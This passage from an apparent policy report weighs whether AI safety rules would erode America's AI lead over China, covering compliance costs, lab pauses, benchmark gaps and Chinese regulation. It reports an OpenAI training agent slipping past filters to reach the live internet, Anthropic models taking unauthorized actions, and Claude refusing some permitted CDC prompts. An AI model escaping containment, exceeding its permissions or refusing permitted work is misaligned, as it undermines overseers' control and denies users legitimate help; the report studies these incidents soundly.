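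A company that wants to meet an EU commissioner has to join the EU Transparency Register and declare its yearly lobbying budget and the laws that interest it. But some of the most important lobbying on the AI Act took place in Paris and Berlin, and the register does not cover meetings with national ministers there. Cédric O, the former French digital minister who warned that the Act could kill Mistral, had joined the company as an adviser at its founding. The French magazine *Capital* reported in December 2023 that he had paid about €176 for shares then worth some €23 million. He therefore had a financial interest in the outcome, but he also knew the company from the inside, and the French government had good reasons of its own to want a domestic supplier.

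The British register reveals the least. It covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. An AI company does not have to register when its own employees discuss a testing law with a minister. Government departments also publish lists of ministers' meetings, but often describe the subject in a few words, such as "to discuss AI". A researcher could learn from those lists that a meeting happened, but not whether anyone had threatened to withhold a model.

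### Interest and truth

He and Heeks note the criticism that the "AI cold war" narrative promotes the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors. The evidence about a16z, Meta and Scale AI supports that criticism, but it does not show whether China is close behind or whether a safety rule would let China catch up.

When a speaker has an interest in a claim, their word should count for little, but it should not count against the claim. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks a claim about China has a 50% chance of being true. An independent analyst would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from her should raise the listener's confidence to 80%. A company that profits from the claim might make it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from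 the company should raise the listener's confidence only to about 51%.

By the same reasoning, a statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slower pace in September 2026, they were proposing to delay their own products. Sacks would answer that they expected the delay to hurt their rivals more, and outsiders cannot easily rule that out. A speaker's interests also rarely all favor the same side. OpenAI gains from lighter regulation, but it would lose a great deal if an accident with one of its models led Congress to shut down its research.

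Interests matter most when nobody else can check the claim. Sacks said the American lead was six to nine months. Anyone can check this by comparing American and Chinese models, so his portfolio hardly affects the question. A developer's interests matter more when it privately estimates how long a safety test would delay its next model, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

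## How much would safety rules slow AI development?

A safety rule delays an AI developer if it makes the developer wait, or if it takes up people and chips that would otherwise have been used for the next model. Some of the evidence on these delays is public, including the text of the laws. In 2026 OpenAI also published enough about its own pauses for outsiders to count the days.

### Which steps make a developer wait?

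California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The law requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A company that already publishes a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, can put the summary there. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Staff can do all of this while training continues.

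The law can still delay a release indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which may include promises not to release a model until they have dealt with a certain danger. OpenAI's framework contained such a promise. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

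The EU's AI Act goes further for models that pose systemic risk, because its testing and security duties apply whatever the company has promised. CSET notes that the Act is vague about how to meet these duties, which is why most large developers signed the code of practice. Signatories normally give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on sale in the EU, but they can release the model without waiting for a reply. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after its release.

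An approval scheme would make developers wait by design. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes one for the largest AI projects, in which a developer would need permission to begin a large training run and again to release the finished model. Waiting for permission to train would reduce a country's lead more than waiting for permission to release, because nobody can work on a model that has not begun training.

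| Step | Required by | What it can hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | SB 53; EU code of practice | Nothing, once the company has written it |
| Reporting incidents | SB 53; AI Act | Nothing |
| Reporting on risks at release | SB 53; EU code of practice | Release, if the report is late |
| Testing for dangerous abilities and reducing risks | AI Act; SB 53 where the company has promised it | Release, if tests run late or find a problem |
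| Securing models against theft | AI Act; SB 53 where the company has promised it | Training, while engineers rebuild systems |
| Permission to train | Approval scheme | Training |
| Permission to release | Approval scheme | Release |

China already requires every AI service for the public to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it launches. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, and infer that such reviews "can coexist with a fast-moving industry". The regulator does let many models through, but the total doesn't show how long each one waited. Abiri describes an early case in which the review delayed Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months in 2023. Baidu released a new version of the underlying model during the wait, so development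 continued.

### What compliance costs

The best official estimate is for a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden but that never took effect. It would have required companies training very large models to report to the department every quarter. The department expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company, or about eight weeks of one person's work. With only five companies, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each.

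Trade associations told the department that its estimate was much too low. Their members would have had to follow the rule, so they had an interest in a high figure, but they also knew their own costs. Rinehart, who writes for the free-market American Enterprise Institute and is wary of AI legislation, asked three AI chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours for the first year. Their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140. He calls his estimates "heroic", and a chatbot's guess is weak evidence of how much paperwork a company would face. The highest cost forecast he cites, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, came from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company.

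These sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the combined cost of chips, energy and staff for training the most computing-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. If that continued, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Even $815,500 is less than 0.1% of that.

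Much of the paperwork also existed before the laws did. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI now covers both SB 53 and the AI Act in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the framework it already had. Some duplication remains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. But a company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline.

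Estimates of paperwork leave out the larger expense of making models safer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare figure for one safety measure. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI expanded the system that monitors its models for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. It estimates that this system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than training it). No law required that level of monitoring, but a strict one could, which would leave fewer chips for training new models.

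OpenAI has reasons to stress both how seriously it takes safety and how many resources safety requires. It says the amount varies widely between kinds of work, and it does not disclose how much of its computing the 20% applies to.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was practising web searches in training, using a stored copy of the web, when it got through a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet.

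OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on.

Eleven days is about 6% of a six-month lead. That probably overstates the training time lost, because the wider pause began after the incident itself and researchers could still plan experiments and work with weaker models. But it leaves out other delays that security problems caused at OpenAI that year. In August the company had described a separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was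 still on hold, and it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two pauses add up to 25 days, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the other work was delayed.

The company slowed Astra's development on 7 August and had a version on public sale by early December. The slowdown therefore delayed the release by less than four months, and the company would have needed some of that time to finish the model anyway.

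A pause at one company also need not set its country back. While OpenAI waited in August, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Anthropic did stop some work after its own incidents, but had resumed most of it by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). As long as another American laboratory is about equally advanced and keeps going, the American lead hardly changes. A law that stopped every American laboratory at once would set the country back by the full length of the pause.

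The September pause is an imperfect guide to how much delay a legally required pause would cause. OpenAI decided what to stop and when its own fixes were good enough. A regulator would have had to learn the details and check the fixes, which might have taken weeks longer. But a rule requiring OpenAI to test its filters before the training run might have caught the gap and made the pause unnecessary. Some of the delay from safety rules replaces delay that developers would otherwise face later, after an accident.

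### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have often released AI products later in Europe than in the United States. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in America in December 2024 and in the EU almost twelve weeks later. Apple's AI features for the iPhone reached the EU in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American release. Meta launched its assistant in Europe that March, after pausing its plans the previous summer. A month later it released Llama 4 under a licence that denied the models to developers based in the EU.

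The AI Act's safety duties explain few of these delays. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for its delay, and Meta paused its assistant after Ireland's privacy regulator objected to the company's use of people's posts for training. Sora was also late in Britain, where the Act does not apply. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and five days later OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and America at the same time. Fear of future rules may have influenced some earlier decisions, but companies may also blame regulators for delays caused by a shortage of computing power.

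In June 2026, a US government export-control letter took Anthropic's newest models off the market, the most abrupt interruption for European customers that year.

None of these European delays shows that a laboratory took longer to build a model. Llama 4, for example, had been built even if developers in Europe could not download it. A late release loses sales, but it shortens the technical lead only if the lost revenue or the extra work delays the next model.

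### Evidence from other kinds of regulation

Economists have studied the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), more closely than any AI law. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Relative to American deals, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The comparison covers only the first months under the law, and its figures would include the effect of anything else that hurt European start-ups but not American ones at the time.

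Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), they estimate that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. The missing new apps matter more than the abandoned ones, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed.

These effects are serious, and supporters of AI rules should not dismiss them. But while a lone app developer who earns a few thousand euros a year may well give up when a law adds a fixed cost of the same size, a company preparing a billion-dollar training run will not give up over a few hundred hours of reporting. The investment study is more relevant, since frontier developers depend on outside money. Still, investors clearly did not pull out after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser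 put that year's spending on AI infrastructure by the largest cloud companies at roughly $725 billion, though it might have been higher without the law.

Critics of the race argument prefer evidence from environmental law. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find savings that repay some or all of the cost of compliance, an idea now known as the Porter hypothesis. Abiri cites it, along with a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But the review also concluded that the benefits of the resulting innovation do not seem to outweigh the costs for the companies, a weaker result than Porter and van der Linde hoped for.

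The Porter hypothesis fits AI only loosely. A factory that pollutes is often wasting fuel or raw materials, so a cleaner process can pay for itself. Something similar could happen in AI if better monitoring caught agents that cheat on their training tasks and learn nothing useful. But economists measured the environmental effects over years and across whole industries, while the race argument is about months at a handful of companies. Abiri also reports IBM's claim that new standards for tracking the origin of data cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%. But IBM sells AI governance software, and data clearance is a small part of building a frontier model.

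Abiri also relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) disputes that regulation explains why Europe has so few large technology companies. She accepts that digital rules have real costs, especially for smaller firms, but gives more weight to Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Europe was already far behind when the GDPR took effect, which supports her argument.

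Graylin and Rosenwasser favour regulation but are less forgiving of Europe's rules, calling its scarcity of frontier companies a sign of "the risks of over-regulation", made worse by limited venture capital. Bradford's explanation seems better for a gap that opened decades ago. But it is little help in estimating how much a new rule would slow a laboratory in San Francisco, which has plenty of capital and can hire from all over the world. A badly designed law could delay such a laboratory by two months even if it were far ahead of its European rivals.

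### Small firms

The GDPR studies apply best to small companies, which most frontier safety rules leave out. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither law is meant for small developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model in California still has to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that covering only a few rich developers also lets the regulator review each case more promptly and thoroughly.

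The EU's rules cover more models. The documentation duties apply to general-purpose models of every size, except most open-source ones. The think tank interface describes a standard form meant to make these duties easier to meet.

Broader AI laws can cost ordinary businesses far more. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, Rinehart (2025) used four AI models to estimate that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions about matters like jobs and housing, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The estimate is as rough as his others, but even the low end, $200,000 a year, would hurt a start-up that raises $2 million a year. Opponents of frontier safety rules sometimes cite such figures, although AB 1018 covers different companies and risks.

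A delay at a small firm matters to the race argument only if the firm is at the frontier or might soon get there. Rising training costs make that less likely, though a cheaper way of building models could change this.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China in AI, both countries normally advance at the same pace, and a safety rule slows every leading American developer equally.

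| Effect of the rule | Development time lost | Lead left |
|---|---|---|
| One pause of eleven days | 0.4 months | 5.6 months |
| One delay of four weeks | 0.9 months | About 5 months |
| Progress 5% slower for two years | 1.2 months | 4.8 months |
| Progress 25% slower for two years | 6 months | None |

The time lost to slower progress is the percentage slowdown multiplied by the length of the period. At 5%, American developers make 22.8 months' worth of progress in 24 months and lose 1.2 months. Small percentages therefore matter if a rule lasts. A 12.5% slowdown would use up a six-month lead in four years. Recurring delays also add up. A rule that stopped training for four weeks twice a year would use up the same lead in a little over three years.

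Reporting rules such as SB 53 would slow development by far less than these figures. At a laboratory with 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, compliance would have to take up 100,000 of those hours to slow progress by 5%, assuming progress depended only on the researchers' time. That is almost ninety times Rinehart's highest estimate for the federal reporting rule.

Monitoring on the scale OpenAI describes could slow development more. Suppose the inference that needs monitoring takes up half of a laboratory's computing power, and monitoring it takes 20% as much again. This adds a tenth to the total. If progress is proportional to computing power, it slows by about 9%, a loss of 2.2 months over two years. The true figure is probably lower, because doubling a laboratory's chips does not double its progress. Since OpenAI already does this monitoring, a law requiring it would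 slow the company down only if it would otherwise have stopped monitoring.

The example probably overstates the setback from safety rules. It counts every delay as lost development time, although many would postpone only a release. It also assumes that China's pace would not change, but Chinese developers who learn partly by copying American models would slow down too. In one respect, the example may understate the setback. If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, each month will bring larger advances than the one before, so a country that loses a month in 2028 will give up more progress than it would have in 2026.

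## Would slower development hand the lead to China?

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from about five weeks to nine months. Chinese developers came closer to the best American models that summer and seem to have fallen further behind by December, but much of the disagreement between estimates comes from differences in the tests used. A delay that would erase the whole lead on one measure could erase only a small part of it on another.

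### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. In this method, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. The probability is one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated these abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

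DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's scale. This means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. On a well-known public science test, V4 scored 90%, one point below Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a reasoning test with unpublished questions, V4 scored 46% and Opus 4.6 63%. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so tests with unpublished questions are better evidence. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before it knew the results.

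The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index in a similar way. It finds that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out in December 2025 and scored about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, which came out that April.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scored 57 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), three points below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap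 with U.S*.

Other tests of the same model gave different results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. The first index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 does well. The gap was larger in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

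*중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that by late October a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis then revised the index, adding harder reasoning, real software and science tasks, and more unpublished questions. In early December the same Kimi model scored 47 and ranked twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's article on why American models have pulled ahead again. The new test explains much of the drop, but American companies had also released new models in the meantime. In November *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

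| Date | Measure | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) | Under 3 months, down from more than a year |
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, using Artificial Analysis scores | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, using Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
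| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to 9 months |

Some well-known estimates give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put it at 2.7% (reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026) and called it "effectively closed" (quoted by Business Today, 2026). Stanford's previous report found a gap of about 9% in January 2024 and 2% in February 2025. Those comparisons used ratings from a website where people vote between two models' answers. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so the percentage has no natural meaning and can't be converted into months. The ratings do show that voters had come to like the best Chinese models almost as much as the best American ones.

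Nearly all these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The race argument depends on how long China will take to match today's American models, which may be longer. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would need about eight and a half months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about five months behind on the same index. The published scores also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the announcement. If American laboratories hold back more of their work than Chinese ones do, the true lead is longer than the measured one.

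### What sets the gap?

Computing power is probably the largest factor. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments to find out which ideas work. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

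American export controls limit which AI chips China can buy, and Chinese factories cannot yet make up the difference. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smugglers fill part of the gap. Epoch's best guess is that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

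The lead also depends on money and talent. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web, though these figures miss much of what the Chinese state spends. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. China is stronger on talent. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that the country produces more top AI researchers than any other (Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). Many have moved to the United States, where junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

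Requiring American developers to publish a safety plan would not remove any of these advantages. If computing power matters as much as Epoch AI thinks, selling China large numbers of advanced chips could shorten the lead more than most safety rules would. A rule that kept American chips idle for months, however, could also shorten it significantly.

### What China learns from American models

Chinese developers have kept within months of the leaders with about a tenth of the computing power, partly by designing more efficient models and partly by learning from other people's work. A laboratory that sees a rival succeed learns that the result is possible, and often roughly how to achieve it. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, several other laboratories produced their own within months. Epoch AI notes that American developers also learn from Chinese ones by reading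 their papers and studying their open models.

Distillation mostly helps the follower, which can train its model on a stronger model's final answers, reasoning and attempts at long tasks. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a much smaller one, the smaller model scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1. The smallest distilled model lost more, scoring 28.9% on a harder test where R1 scored 79.8%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

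People disagree about how much Chinese companies' progress depends on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic said that groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. 祁 points out that these are Anthropic's own findings and that the companies have not confirmed all the details. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, attributes Kimi K3 to good work on familiar problems such as data, algorithms and model design, done with far fewer resources than American companies have.

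An American delay also slows Chinese developers to the extent that they copy American work. If L is the American lead, d is the delay, and s is the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American work, the lead is L − (1 − s)d once both sides have adjusted. For example, if the lead is eight months, the delay is three months, and s is one half, the United States ends up six and a half months ahead. The value of s is unknown, but Anthropic's accusations and how quickly others followed o1 suggest that it is above zero, while Lambert's account of Kimi K3 suggests that it is well below one.

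The Chinese slowdown would also lag the American one. A developer eight months behind still has eight months of American work to copy, so a short pause would at first shrink the lead by almost the full length of the delay. The lead would recover only when Chinese developers ran out of new American work to copy. Distillation draws on the newest model available, so the lag would be shorter for that method.

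A rule that delays the release of finished models but lets training continue might even lengthen the American lead. Chinese developers could not train their own models on the outputs of an unreleased model, while its American developers could still use it to build the next one. American companies would lose sales during the delay.

A follower can catch up by copying, but it has to innovate to get ahead. Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with a tenth of the computing power will innovate faster than the leaders. A modest American delay is therefore more likely to narrow the lead than to reverse it. If American developers stopped for a year or two, however, Chinese researchers would have time to make their own advances, as DeepSeek already has.

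American companies are making distillation harder. 祁 argues that less American ability is now leaking out while more of it goes into building the next American model. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because Anthropic uses AI in its own research. If he is right, the American lead will grow, but each month of delay will also reduce it by more, because less American ability is leaking out.

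### Does China do without rules?

China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, although opponents of American safety rules often imply that Chinese developers face none. Sheehan calls China's regulations the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years.

Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file details of them with China's internet regulator. A 2023 regulation requires generative AI services to pass a security assessment. For this assessment, a company asks its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. The company must also screen the model's training data. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and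 in the file's metadata.

The regulator eased the 2023 rules before they took effect. Its April draft would have made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data and their models' output, and given them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version, published that July, requires companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy and drops the three-month deadline. It also exempts research and any service not offered to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without waiting for approval.

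According to Sheehan, the rules did slow Chinese companies at first. Some waited months for permission to launch, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. China's best models were then far behind, and the gap looked likely to widen. But Chinese companies soon nearly caught up with their American competitors. He does not claim that regulation caused this, and gives more weight to capital, talent and computing power. He also credits Beijing's habit of writing narrow rules quickly and leaving the details to technical standards that companies help to shape.

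In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues instead that the same rules do little to protect the Chinese public and mainly signal to the industry that the government wants it to grow. She thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk of accidents later. The easing of the 2023 draft supports her view, as does Sheehan's own remark that enforcement has become more "streamlined and reasonable".

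Sheehan's and Zhang's accounts can both be true, because a regulator can examine every chatbot before launch and still be lenient with companies it wants to succeed. Sheehan's evidence shows that an AI industry can grow quickly under compulsory review before release. If Zhang is right about enforcement, that evidence is a weaker guide to how an industry would fare if officials strictly enforced an equally demanding rule. It has almost no bearing on limits on training, which China has not imposed.

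Most of China's rules also have a different purpose from American and European safety rules. A model can pass the test on subversive speech and still help someone attack a power grid. When British and American officials tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to break into computer systems (UK AISI and CAISI). So opponents of American rules have a point when they say that Chinese developers have had few legal duties to prevent catastrophes. But the race argument depends only on how much time a rule takes, and a month spent checking a model's views on the Communist Party delays a developer as much as a month spent checking whether the model can design a virus.

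The difference in purpose may be narrowing. Sheehan notes that over the past two years Chinese regulators have also turned their attention to psychological harm and job losses. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The announcement is not law, and the standards could just be more content control. If they included tests for dangerous abilities, Chinese developers would face some of the same delays as American ones.

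### Is China racing to AGI?

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, public services and daily life. Its target is for new AI devices and agents to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it sets no date for building AGI. A government that followed this plan would care more about cheap, reliable models than about being the first to build the most powerful one.

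Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. Such statements attract engineers and investors, as they do in California, but both companies do train models near the frontier. Americans who worry about losing the lead may not care whether the company that takes it was following a state plan.

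Beijing's aims may also be changing. Epoch AI sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) that the government is leaning towards a stronger push for AGI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay suggests that at least some people near the leadership take superintelligence seriously. That belief could make Beijing more willing to agree on limits, or more anxious to build superintelligence first. American politicians who share the belief have drawn both conclusions.

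People who suspect a hidden programme can also say that published plans prove little. Beijing writes them partly to direct provincial officials and would have no reason to mention a secret military project. The best evidence against a large secret programme is physical, because training frontier models takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. But estimates of the number of smuggled chips differ by more than a million, so outsiders could miss a substantial project, though it would still have much less computing capacity than the American laboratories.

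### What is a lead of some months worth?

For those who want to reach superintelligence first, the value of a few months' lead depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. scaling01 reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country eight months ahead has models that can handle tasks four times as long. If those models also speed up research, the lead may grow by itself, and losing two months of it could be serious. If progress slows or the follower can copy quickly, the same two months will make little difference. Even if China's models became as good as America's, the United States would keep much of the advantage its chips provide, since a country with seven times the computing power can run many more copies of an equally good model.

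A lead of some months matters much less to those who want the world to build on American technology. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as an American model from eight months earlier, which is good enough for many businesses, and that it cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than an Anthropic model it outranked, and that Moonshot planned to let companies and governments run it on their own systems. But 祁 writes that some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost per task as well as ability, which threatens the main selling point of Chinese models. A safety rule could affect this competition by raising prices or discouraging open releases, but a delay of a few weeks at the frontier would make little difference.

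## Do safety rules weaken national defence or strengthen it?

A safety rule's net effect on national security depends on both the delay it causes and the dangers it removes. A rule that shortens the American lead by a month could still leave the country safer if it prevents a theft or a cyberattack. A rule could also weaken the armed forces without affecting the lead, for instance by keeping them from using a capable model.

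### Do civilian safety laws reach the armed forces?

None of the main AI safety laws regulates how armies use AI. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military and national security systems, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on developers, not on customers such as the Pentagon. American states also have very little constitutional power to regulate the federal government's operations.

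A civilian rule can still affect the military through its suppliers, because government agencies often use the same models as everyone else. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had chosen those refusals itself, and it worked with its partners to fix the problem. Defence and intelligence agencies already had Claude Gov, a separate version with looser terms of use. Making a separate version costs money, but it lets a developer follow a civilian rule without applying the same limits to the military.

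Defence contractors also build products on commercial models, and those products would suffer if fear of lawsuits led a developer to withhold a model. Complying with safety rules could also take engineers away from defence projects, although the reporting duties now in force occupy few of them. But some engineers want limits on military AI. When Anthropic went to court over its limits on military use, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An army that accepts some limits may find it easier to recruit such people.

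### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how that case began. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself.

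That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei explained in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The first reason is partly military, since a weapon that picks the wrong target can kill the soldiers who rely on it.

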